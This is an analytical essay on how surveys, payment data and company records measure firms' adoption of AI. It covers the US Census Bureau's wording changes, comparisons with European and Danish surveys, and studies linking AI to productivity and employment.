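On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", but kept the same examples and two-week period. In the first survey with the new wording, 17.3% of firms said yes, according to the full results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Very little of the increase can be growth in AI use. The rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point.

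The Bureau had found problems with the old wording in further interviews, and Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes its explanation. Some respondents did not think their business produced goods or services, so they decided the question did not apply to them. Others answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. The imaginary retailer could easily have answered no too, since it sells coats but does not make them.

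The new wording also changed the comparison between sectors. Among the five large industries that Allen examined, the rate of reported AI use rose by 47% in professional services, which include law, accounting and engineering, and by 159% in manufacturing. But professional services gained more in percentage points, 10.6 compared with 7.5. These figures imply that the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing.

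A likely reason is that a law firm produces text and advice, so a lawyer who drafted documents with AI could already answer yes to the old question. A manufacturer that used AI in its sales office but not in its factory had to answer no. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new wording. An economist studying why manufacturers were so far behind would have been trying to explain a gap that came partly from the wording of the question.

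Under the new wording, reported AI use also rises more clearly with firm size. Under the old wording, firms with fewer than 50 employees reported about as much AI use as firms with 50 to 249. The stronger link with size would be expected if larger firms have more departments, because a firm can answer yes if just one department uses AI.

### The cost of breaking the series

Changing the question made the old and new results impossible to compare directly. A Census economist who spoke to Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, had opposed the change for this reason. The Bureau would have to start again and could no longer track the growth in AI use from 2023 to 2025. That is a serious loss because those were the first years after ChatGPT's release.

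Kharazian supported the change because a large share of Americans work in areas such as finance, sales and customer service, where AI is already changing what people do. Kharazian also rejected the criticism that the new wording picks up weaker uses of AI, but that criticism is partly right. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the original question concerned production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. Under the new wording, a firm can answer yes whether it uses AI to draft a few emails or to run its warehouse.

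The case for changing the wording is still stronger, because a long series is valuable only if respondents understand the question in roughly the same way, and the interviews showed that they did not. A statistical office can reduce the damage from the break in the series by giving part of its sample the old wording for a few months. The difference between the two groups' answers then shows how much of the jump in each sector and size class comes from the new wording.

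### Readings in 2026 and another new wording

The rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. This 7.3-point increase is about as large as the earlier jump but is much better evidence that AI use has grown, because the Bureau asked the same question throughout. Firms' forecasts were also fairly accurate. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% used it in the second quarter of 2026. Use among retailers was below average, at around 14% in May.

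The wording then changed again. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly called AI. The Bureau also replaced the examples, which were mostly techniques, such as machine learning, with uses, such as forecasting, pricing, marketing and quality control.

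The rate was 24.2% in the first survey with this wording and 25.0% in the next, which covered the two weeks ending 1 November 2026. The small fall when this wording was introduced is weak evidence that the new wording lowered the rate, since the rate had dropped by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 while the wording stayed the same.

The new name and the new examples may also have had opposite effects. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which few shopkeepers would say they use. But a retailer who reads the word "forecasting" could think of software it had never considered AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now say they do not know whether they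 use AI. That share rose after the wording changed, but nobody has shown that the new wording caused the increase.

### The comparison with Europe

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms seemed to show the reverse. Bick and colleagues argue that the survey questions account for much of this contradiction. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that lists eight AI technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and language generation. A firm counts as a user if it uses any of them for any business purpose.

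European firms also report what they use AI for. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and 21% in production. Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production.

Bick and colleagues used this European pattern to predict the US rate. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US. For a country with 7% on the narrow measure, the pattern predicts about 34% on the broad one, roughly the level of the Netherlands. When the Census Bureau later asked its new question, 17% of firms reported using AI, half the predicted rate.

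The real discrepancy is larger, because the US production rate had reached 10% by October 2025. From that rate, Bick and colleagues predict a broad rate of 45.4%. (Multiplying by five would give 50%, so their predicted broad rate evidently rises less than proportionally with the production rate.) The new wording therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between 10% and 45.4%.

Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but Bick and colleagues found that doing the same with the US data makes little difference. They think Eurostat's list of technologies matters more because it can remind firms of software they would not otherwise call AI. Two supplements to the US survey support this explanation. They asked about more technologies or more business functions and found higher rates of AI use.

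The period a survey asks about may also matter. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, so a firm that uses AI only for its quarterly accounts would usually answer no, whereas the European question asks whether the firm uses a technology at all.

The European ratio may also be a poor guide to American answers. European firms can report marketing and production separately, but American firms had only one question to answer, and some that used AI only in marketing may have said yes because they did use AI. If so, the 7% already includes some uses outside production, and applying the European ratio to it would overstate the total. Some firms in the interviews made the opposite mistake and said no although they used AI, but the interviews do not show which mistake was more common.

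Bick and colleagues conclude that the contrast between high AI use by US workers and low use by US firms was "mostly illusory". They are clearly right that the old question exaggerated the contrast, since the rate reported by firms nearly doubled within weeks of the wording change. It is less certain that the wording explains most of the contrast, because firms still report only half or less of the predicted use.

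### Four figures for late 2025

Allen compares the Census results with two other US surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI at work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives about their firms.

| Survey | Systems counted | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Any AI | 18% | Firms |
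| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Generative AI | 41% | Workers who use it |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Language models | 54% | Workers whose firm uses them |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Any AI | 78% | Workers whose firm uses it |

The 18% figure is firm-weighted, so each firm counts once. The 54% and 78% figures are employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. If ten people at a firm of 10,000 use a language model, all 10,000 count in an employment-weighted rate as working for a firm that uses AI.

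Data from Allen and Willison show how much weighting changes the result. The last column of the table below gives average AI use in six Census surveys up to October 2026. The figure for the smallest firms is a simple average of the four size classes in Willison's chart.

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
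| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The same firms' answers give an overall adoption rate of 23% when each rate is weighted by the share of firms, and 34% when it is weighted by the share of employment. Firms with 250 or more employees hardly affect the first figure, because they make up less than 1% of firms, but they account for two thirds of the second.

JBizNews (2026) reports that weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's rate for November 2025 to January 2026 from 18% to roughly 32%. Weighting accounts for about 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Allen considers differences in samples and units of analysis the most important reason for that gap, but the Census data suggest that they explain less of it than Allen thinks.

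Part of the remaining gap comes from the list of technologies that executives could report. Including technologies other than language models raised their figure from 54% to 78%. But even their 54% for language models alone is well above the Census Bureau's 32% for every kind of AI, so the gap must have other causes too.

One reason for the gap between the Census and executive figures may be that executives know more about their firms than the people who fill in the Census questionnaire, though Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about this. Allen suggests that Census respondents may also have become used to treating the question as being about substantial use, even after the Bureau broadened it. Both of these would make the Census figure too low. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI, which would make their figure too high.

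The survey of workers offers a rough check on the Census figure. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, while 32% worked for a firm that used AI at all, according to the Census data. The Census survey covers only private firms with employees, so government employees and the self-employed might explain the three-point difference. Even then, the two figures would be consistent only if nearly everyone at an AI-using firm used it, which is implausible. If half of them did, about 70% of workers would have to work for such a firm.

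This comparison suggests that the Census survey misses many firms where people use AI. Some employees may use it without telling their managers. Allen doubts that this hidden use is still a major reason for the gaps, because executives report such high adoption. That is a good argument about the executive survey, but hidden use could still affect the Census survey, which different people answer.

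The smaller gap between 41% of workers and the executives' 54% is to be expected, because an employment-weighted rate includes everyone at a firm that uses AI, even workers who don't use it themselves.

People sometimes overlook the weights when they repeat these numbers. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives 78% as the adoption rate of US businesses, and Goldschlag also describes it as a percentage of US firms. Allen instead describes it as the share of workers whose firms use AI. A reader who applied it to the number of firms would count millions of small businesses as users based on answers that mainly reflect large ones.

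### What firms pay for

Payment records do not depend on respondents knowing what they use. Ramp handles spending for its business customers and counts a customer as an AI user if it pays an AI company. By this measure, 26% of Ramp's customers used AI in January 2025 and 46.6% in December. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share had passed 50% by September 2026.

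Kharazian used these data to argue that the Census Bureau was undercounting. The interviews with respondents support that claim, but the question's wording explains only part of the difference. With the new question, the Census rate rose to about 18%, still far below Ramp's 46.6%.

Ramp's figures describe only its own customers. Because these firms have signed up for online expense management, they are probably more willing than average to buy other new software. Goldschlag warns that without reweighting, such data cannot show national trends in AI use. If Ramp gains many technology customers one year and many restaurants the next, the adoption rate it reports will change even if no firm changes what it buys.

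The payment data also miss some users. FRED Blog points out that the data exclude free tools and AI features inside other software, and Ramp believes it undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini with their office software. These omissions lower the measured rate, while the selection of customers probably raises it, and it is not known whether the two errors are similar in size.

Ramp's definition of AI depends on who sells the software. The imaginary retailer would count as an AI user because of its subscription for product texts, but not because of a demand forecast built by its own staff, even if the forecast saved far more money than the subscription did. Ramp's index therefore mainly measures paid generative AI. Unlike the Census Bureau's basic question, it is useful for comparing suppliers. In Ramp's data, OpenAI had more than twice as many paying customers as Anthropic in December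 2025, but Anthropic had overtaken it by October 2026.

### When executives report no effect

The 78% comes from the US part of *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors. They asked firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 69% of firms used AI, and Australia had the lowest rate, at 59%. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41%.

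More than 90% of executives said that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed labour productivity. The average estimated gain in productivity was 0.29%. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%.

According to Goldschlag, the survey counted systems ranging from language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI. A car manufacturer that installed its robots in 2015 may have seen a large gain in output, but before the three years the survey covered. It could truthfully report that it uses AI and that AI has had no effect. A consultancy that bought a few chatbot subscriptions last month could report the same. The manufacturer's answer doesn't show whether robots raise productivity, and the consultancy's comes too early to show what effect the chatbots will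 have.

The share reporting no effect also depends on whether the total includes firms that don't use AI. NBER gives the 89% as a share of executives, and 31% of the firms did not use AI. If the 89% includes those firms, the 11% that reported an effect were all users, and they made up about 16% of users. On the same assumption, the overall average change of 0.29% works out to about 2.6% among firms that reported a change, so an average near zero can reflect a moderate gain at a small number of firms.

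Even a real gain may be too small for an executive to notice. US employees in the study used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If it saved each of them half an hour in a forty-hour week, that would be about 1.25% of their working time. Few executives could distinguish that from the effects of a new product or a weak month. Goldschlag expects the problem to get worse, because firms that have used AI for years will also have changed their staff, equipment and ways of working.

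AI-using firms reported nearly the same effects on employment whether the Census Bureau defined AI use narrowly or broadly. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Bureau has twice asked these firms how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, when the Bureau still asked about AI use in production, 94.6% reported no change, 2.8% an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, when the question about AI use was broader, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

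These results are good evidence that few firms had cut or added jobs because of AI by early 2026. They are weaker evidence that AI's effect on jobs stayed the same over the two years, because the later group included many firms that used AI only outside production.

The evidence on productivity is even weaker, because executives usually know whether their firm has dismissed people but find productivity harder to observe. A firm that uses robots, forecasts and a chatbot also has to give one answer for all of them. In the United States, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over the next three years, while employees expected 0.9%. These surveys therefore partly record opinion, which depends on whom the researchers ask.

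## Surveys that separate one AI technology from another

Some surveys ask about each AI technology or each part of a business separately, instead of collecting a single answer for all of a firm's AI. Two detailed examples are a Danish survey from 2023 and 2024 and a supplement to the US Census Bureau's business survey, published in 2026.

### Twelve technologies in Denmark

Statistics Denmark surveyed private firms with at least five employees in summer 2023 and autumn 2024. It received 2,326 and 1,907 completed responses, from about a fifth of the firms it approached each time. Pulito and colleagues linked the answers to government registers that record each firm's finances and its employees' education and occupations. They used 2022 register data to predict AI use, which reduces the risk that AI had already changed the workforce being measured, though the risk remains for firms that adopted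 AI before 2022.

The researchers sorted the technologies into three groups. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the imaginary retailer.

| Group | Technologies | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI | Machine learning, language processing, machine vision, voice recognition | Demand forecast |
| Generative AI (2024 only) | Large language models and similar tools | Product texts, ordering agent |
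| Other advanced technologies | Robots, automated guided vehicles, automated storage, radio-frequency tags, touch screens and kiosks, augmented reality, automated decision-making | Returns chatbot |

The questionnaire defines automated decision-making as software that applies "algorithmic rules or models" without human intervention. The returns chatbot belongs in this third group because it applies a fixed rule on its own.

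The adoption rates of 31% for core AI and 50% for generative AI are not fully comparable, because the core AI rate appears to combine both years and the generative AI rate comes from 2024 alone. The generative AI rate may also include firms where a few employees use ChatGPT on their own initiative. About half of core AI users had only one of the four core technologies, and 6% had all four.

Moving generative AI from one group to another changes the main result considerably. In slides from November 2025, Pulito and colleagues still listed generative AI under core AI and put Danish adoption at 31 to 56%. The upper figure presumably includes generative AI.

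Of the firms, 23% did not know whether they used core AI, and the researchers counted them as non-users. That choice affects the adoption rate almost as much. Leaving these firms out would raise the rate from 31% to about 40%, and counting them all as users would raise it to 54%.

As a check, Statistics Denmark also asked residents aged 18 to 64 whether their workplace used core AI, and 33% said yes. Pulito and colleagues note that this is close to the 31% found among firms and take it as a sign that managers report AI use reliably. But a survey of workers weights firms roughly by how many people they employ, so if large firms use more AI, the workers' figure should be clearly higher than the firms' figure. Many workers probably did not know what their employer used, since 53% of managers reported AI at their workplace, compared with 24% of production workers.

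### Which graduates predict which technology

The study mainly concludes that firms with a larger share of science and engineering graduates are more likely to use core AI, while firms with a larger share of other university graduates are more likely to use generative AI. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of using each technology rises when a group's share of the workforce is 10 percentage points higher. The estimates compare firms that are in the same industry and region and have similar size, productivity and digital systems.

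| Group of staff | Core AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| University graduates in science and engineering | +1.6 | +1.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Other university graduates | +1.8 | +3.1 |

These estimates are less clear-cut than the conclusion. Science graduates are linked about equally strongly to both technologies, but the link is statistically significant only for core AI, probably because the researchers had twice as many firms for that estimate. Other graduates are linked to core AI at least as strongly as science graduates are. When the researchers also controlled for wages, union membership and the shares of women and immigrants, the link between science graduates and core AI fell to 1.0 point and was no longer significant.

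The evidence for a difference is stronger for the other graduates. With the extra controls, their link with generative AI rises to 4.7 points, while their link with core AI stays at 1.7. For science graduates, the link with core AI is strongest in manufacturing, where a 10-point higher share of them goes with a 4.5-point higher probability of using it. This is plausible, since a factory may need engineers to make a camera recognise faulty parts, whereas a lawyer or copywriter can start using a language model without an engineer's help.

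A yes-or-no question about AI would mix these two kinds of adoption. Suppose a government wants to know which graduates help firms adopt AI. In 2022, before language models spread, most users would have had core AI, and the results for manufacturing would have pointed to engineers. By 2024 generative AI was more common, so the results would have shifted towards other graduates, even if factories needed engineers as much as before.

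Both kinds of AI were more common in firms that kept more of their information in digital form. A one-standard-deviation increase in an index of digital records was associated with a probability of use about 8 percentage points higher for core AI and 9 points higher for generative AI. This is consistent with the idea that firms need usable data before they can use AI, but the index and the AI answers come from the same survey, so a manager who knows the firm's software well may report both more digital records and more AI use.

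Factors that help a firm start using AI may not help it expand that use. Among firms that already had core AI, larger and foreign-owned firms used more of the surveyed technologies. Reliance on cloud services predicted whether a firm used core AI at all, but not how many technologies it used.

### Do small firms use more AI?

Pulito and colleagues write that around 40% of the smallest Danish firms use core AI, compared with roughly 20% of firms with more than 100 employees. Their other results contradict this. Core AI users averaged 63 employees, while non-users averaged 25. A few giant firms could distort those averages, but in the statistical model, a firm with 10% more staff was also about 0.5 percentage points more likely to use core AI.

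The researchers' chart of adoption by firm size is probably mislabelled. It contains the same five pairs of percentages as their chart of adoption by Danish region, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The slides from November 2025 contain the same duplication. The researchers suggest that start-ups may explain the high rate among small firms, but that pattern probably does not exist. The averages and the model are much better evidence, and they show that larger firms use more core AI.

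### Which business functions use which technology

The Danish survey also asked whether firms used AI in six business functions. It did not ask which technology each function used, so the researchers inferred it. For example, if firms with machine learning reported AI in finance more often than similar firms without machine learning, the researchers attributed the difference to machine learning. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points, with a dash where a difference was not statistically significant.

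| Technology | Customer relations | Supply chain | Finance | Personnel | Marketing | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 9.7 | 3.8 | 15.0 | – | 10.3 | 18.5 |
| Language processing | 12.5 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 26.8 | 14.5 |
| Machine vision | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Automated storage | – | 11.1 | – | – | – | – |

Pulito and colleagues conclude that machine learning and language processing spread through a firm, as a general-purpose technology should, while most other AI technologies stay in particular functions. Automated storage fits this description well. Robots are more puzzling, because firms that had them were more likely to report AI in finance but not in production. The questionnaire defines robots as machines that carry out physical tasks, but some respondents may have been thinking of "software robots", programs that copy data between office systems.

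These results leave out generative AI, which the survey covered only in 2024. In a separate calculation, firms with generative AI were more likely to report using AI in each of the six functions, by 12 percentage points for supply chains and 67 for marketing. But this calculation considered one technology at a time, and the same method also links machine vision to AI use in all six functions.

The reason is probably that firms adopt these technologies together. Of the firms with machine vision or machine learning, 29% had both. A calculation that ignores machine learning will therefore include some of its effect in the estimate for machine vision. The overlap between generative AI and language processing was even larger, at 41%, so the separate calculation probably exaggerates how widely generative AI had spread. The 67-point difference in marketing is probably too large for this overlap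 to explain fully.

### Business functions and workers in the United States

From November 2025 to February 2026, the US Census Bureau included a long set of AI questions in its regular business survey. An earlier supplement had combined technologies and applications in one question. The Bureau replaced that question with one about AI techniques and another about business functions, according to its *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), a request for official approval of the new questions. It also added questions about whether employees used AI in their tasks.

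*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the share of firms where workers used AI for tasks was 41%. About 117,000 firms answered the survey, a response rate of around 10%.

Either kind of use can occur without the other. At the imaginary retailer, a copywriter might improve emails with a free chatbot that the managers have never approved. The retailer's demand forecast could run every night without any employee using AI for a task. Given the two percentages, at least 5% of all firms reported no use in a business function even though their workers used AI. If firms with either kind of use counted as users, the adoption rate would be between 23% and 41%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

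The uses differed too. Firms that used AI in any business function did so most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Distribution, production and purchasing were among the least common functions. Workers mainly used generative AI to write or edit (85%), to search for information or technical help (50%) and to analyse documents (47%). Most firms had few uses of either kind: 57% of those that used AI in business functions did so in three or fewer of the 15 functions, and 65% of those whose workers used it had three or fewer worker tasks.

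### The answer on jobs

As in the Census results reported earlier, only about 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Two thirds said they used it only to help people with tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that, of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that 16% of AI-using firms had replaced software or equipment with systems that include AI. So far, AI seems to have replaced other software and equipment more often than it has replaced staff.

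Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. Among firms similar in both respects, the number of tasks for which employees used AI had no statistically significant link with such decreases.

Whether AI adoption is linked to job losses therefore depends on how a study defines adoption. Job losses are more frequent at firms that have built AI into several functions, but the supplement provides no clear evidence of a separate link with employees' use of AI to write and search. A study that recorded only workers' use could still find a link, because firms where workers use AI for many tasks may also have it in many functions.

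Bonney and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decreases. A firm that already planned to cut staff might invest in AI to manage with fewer people. Respondents also had to judge whether AI was the reason for a change, and a manager who had just spent heavily on AI may be quicker to credit it with savings. So few firms reported decreases that the result probably depends on several hundred of the 117,000. It is still more informative than a single rate for all AI users, which would not show the difference between the two kinds of use.

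### What lists of technologies miss

Comparisons between years and countries depend on which technologies each survey listed. The Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey asked about the same technologies as the Danish survey, apart from generative AI and automated decision-making. Kristina McElheran and co-authors treated five of them as AI: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. They found that fewer than 6% of US firms used any of the five.

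A recent German survey by the economic research institute ZEW lists AI techniques and uses together. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reproduces the survey's questions. The table shows how the three surveys treat four kinds of system.

| System | United States, 2018 | Denmark, 2023–24 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Not listed | Listed from 2024 | Listed as AI |
| Driverless warehouse vehicles | Counted as AI | Listed, but outside core AI | Listed as AI |
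| Robots | Listed, but not counted as AI | Listed, but outside core AI | Listed as AI if autonomous |
| Customer-service chatbots | Not listed | Not listed | Listed as AI if "AI-supported" |

A warehouse whose only advanced technology was a driverless vehicle would count as an AI user in the US and German surveys but not in the Danish core AI rate. No list has a separate entry for AI agents. Castellacci argues that none is needed, because an agent is a way of using an existing technology. The retailer's ordering agent would then count as generative AI. That is a reasonable way to classify the software, but it would not distinguish using a model to write about coats from using one to buy them.

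All three lists can also miss AI embedded in other software. Suppose the retailer's accounting program receives an update that uses machine learning to flag unusual invoices. Nobody at the retailer decided to adopt machine learning, so the accountant would probably say the firm doesn't use it. The question "do you use AI to check invoices?" is easier to understand, but the accountant would still have to know how the program checks them.

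Embedded AI also makes predictors of adoption harder to interpret. Danish firms that relied on cloud services were about 7 percentage points more likely to use core AI and 12 points more likely to use generative AI. Pulito and colleagues point out that cloud services increasingly include AI tools, so firms may partly be reporting the same purchase twice. The date of adoption is also unclear, since a firm can start using AI when its supplier releases an update.

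Castellacci proposes recording each AI application separately, with its technology, business function and purpose. The US government already keeps an inventory of this kind for its own agencies, with 3,611 applications. Such a record would show which technology the finance department uses, which the Danish researchers had to infer. But someone would still have to recognise embedded AI before adding it to the list. Asking firms which software products they use, and the suppliers which of those products contain AI, would be more likely to find it.

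## Company records: AI staff, patents, robots and firm growth

Survey answers depend on what a manager knows, but firms also leave evidence of AI in job histories, patents and accounts. Babina argues that the choice of records can change a study's conclusions, because some records capture inventions, some capture use and some capture only investors' impressions. The imaginary retailer, for instance, has no AI patents, and its annual report would include only what the directors chose to mention.

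### Counting AI staff

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured US firms' investment in AI by the share of their employees who work on it. They used about 180 million job advertisements and the career histories of some 535 million people worldwide. Other researchers had written lists of AI skills by hand, which can miss new ones. This team instead used the advertisements to calculate how closely each of about 15,000 skills is linked to AI:

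AI score of a skill = advertisements that ask for the skill and also mention AI, machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing / all advertisements that ask for the skill

TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, scored 0.9, because 90% of the advertisements that asked for it also mentioned one of the four core terms. Data modelling scored 0.04 and Microsoft Office 0.003.

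An advertisement's score is the average score of the skills it lists, and the job counts as an AI job if that average is above 0.1. Suppose the retailer wants a forecaster who knows TensorFlow, data modelling, quantitative analysis (which scored 0.03) and Microsoft Office. The average is (0.9 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.003) / 4, or about 0.24, so this is an AI job. If the advertisement instead listed TensorFlow and nine skills that scored as low as Microsoft Office, the average would be 0.09 and the job would not count. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15 gave similar results.

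The researchers then searched the career histories for the 67 highest-scoring skills. They counted someone as AI staff in a given year if one of these skills appeared in the person's job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from around that time. They measured a firm's AI investment as the growth in the share of its US employees who counted as AI staff.

AI staff made up only 0.04% of employees at US public companies in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, their share did not grow at the median firm but rose by at least 2.2 percentage points at the top 1% of firms, so the results depend heavily on a minority of firms.

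Babina and colleagues' main analysis covers 1,993 listed companies outside the technology sector. It compares firms in the same industry and adjusts for starting size, cash and local labour markets. From 2010 to 2018, one standard deviation more growth in AI staff was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employment and 22.3% higher market value. These figures imply that sales per worker rose by only about 1%. Total factor productivity, which compares output with capital as well as labour, did not rise significantly.

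Firms that invested more in AI seem to have grown by selling new products, not by making existing ones more cheaply. They obtained more trademarks and product patents, but not more process patents. Retailers forecast demand mainly to cut waste, so such forecasting is not typical of the AI work behind this growth.

There is fairly good evidence that AI staff contributed to growth, at least in large listed companies. The firms that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their extra growth began only two to three years after the investment. This counts against the possibility that fast growth simply gave firms more money to hire AI specialists. The researchers also looked at firms that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research. These firms could hire AI graduates more easily once demand rose sharply, for reasons that had little to do with their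 own prospects, and they too grew faster.

The method misses the retailer's returns chatbot, because writing fixed rules requires none of the 67 skills. It also misses subscriptions, so a firm that only subscribes to AI would be in the comparison group. Babina and colleagues added purchased AI software to their measure and got very similar results. But their data end in 2018, when there was little generative AI to buy, so this check is weak evidence about today's subscribers.

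### Productivity gains after 2018

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) counted staff with skills ranging from machine learning to generative AI and AI agents. It found that investment in AI was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the previous decade.

Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, a summary from a US technology-policy think tank, reports that one standard deviation more growth in the share of AI staff went with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity. Babina's figure of roughly one percentage point a year is based on these totals.

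The researchers attribute the gains to organization capital (a firm's lasting knowledge) and used job descriptions to identify which jobs create it. They classified 58% of AI jobs as creating it, compared with 31% of other jobs. From 2010 to 2024, the share rose from about half to nearly two thirds among AI jobs but stayed at around a third among other jobs.

A change of definition cannot easily explain why gains appeared only recently, because the new measure shows no gains for the earlier decade either. However, the technology did change. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so these specialists were probably building predictive AI for most of the six years.

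### Three European surveys linked to company accounts

Surveys can include firms that buy AI, and researchers can link the answers to the firms' accounts. *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) does this for Germany in 2018. The survey asked about four AI methods (language understanding, image recognition, machine learning and knowledge-based systems) in five areas of use. Knowledge-based systems include expert systems, so a firm using a modern version of XCON would count as an AI user. Of 5,851 firms, 409 used at least one method, and these users averaged 2.5 of the 20 possible combinations of method and area.

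Firms using AI sold 13.9% more than non-users with the same staff numbers, capital and purchased inputs. The difference fell to about 5.5% when the researchers also allowed for industry, firm age, research activity and past spending on software. More than half of the first figure therefore reflected other differences between the firms, such as how digital they already were.

To separate cause from effect, Czarnitzki and colleagues looked for factors that influence AI use but should not otherwise affect productivity. They chose AI use in the rest of the industry, the firm's past spending on innovation, and internal resistance to innovation. Taken literally, the resulting estimates mean that AI more than triples a firm's sales. That effect is far too large to believe, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates seem too high. They chose resistance because it might discourage firms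 from using AI, but firms that reported resistance were more likely to use AI, perhaps because firms meet resistance only when they try to change.

When the researchers studied sales growth from 2017 to 2018 instead, the same approach gave an extra 4.4 to 6.2%. That still looks high, because AI users' sales grew by only 1.7 percentage points more than other firms' before any adjustment. A simpler calculation that allowed for changes in staff, capital and purchases gave 1.2%. The German data support a positive link between AI and productivity, but its size is very uncertain.

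*Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics* (Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) examines how much French firms' productivity growth varies from year to year, rather than its average. Two firms can both average 2% growth, one growing 2% every year and the other alternating between −8% and 12%. The study uses a survey of about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees, which recorded whether each firm used predictive AI in 2018.

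Productivity growth was 6 to 10% more volatile at firms that used predictive AI than at similar firms that did not. If non-users' growth rates typically varied by 10 percentage points around their average, users' growth rates would vary by 10.6 to 11 points. The difference is modest and does not mean that users were less productive. The researchers did not know when firms had started using AI, so they counted firms that used it in 2018 as users throughout 2014 to 2019, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. The same firms were not unusually volatile in an earlier period, before they could have adopted this kind of AI.

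The extra volatility appeared only at firms that only bought AI from others. Firms that developed their own AI, or did both, were no more volatile than non-users. Among the buyers, the extra volatility was smaller where computer engineers and technicians worked a larger share of the hours. Fontanelli and colleagues suggest that such staff help a firm fit purchased software into its existing work. A study that counts AI staff would miss many of these buyers, including those with the least stable results.

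*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, uses a much broader definition of AI. It analyses an Italian survey from the third quarter of 2024 of firms with at least 50 employees. The questionnaire gave cloud computing, predictive and generative AI, and robotics as examples of AI, so a firm that only rented online storage could count as an AI user.

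Even so, only 11.2% said that AI was important to their business and that they were adopting it. Another 28.4% planned to adopt AI within two years, 33.4% called it unimportant, and 26.9% did not know or did not want to say. Far more than 11.2% of Italian firms of this size use cloud services, so most respondents cannot have taken that example literally. The answer options also combined use with importance, so a firm that used AI but considered it unimportant had no suitable answer. This probably excluded many firms with a few chatbot subscriptions.

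Ropele and Tagliabracci compared how results changed over time at firms that used AI and firms that did not. They found that AI raised labour productivity and profitability. Firms using AI employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment. Because the survey question included robotics, the fall in blue-collar work could come partly from robots rather than from software that learns. The researchers note that the survey groups different kinds of AI together and does not record how much firms use them.

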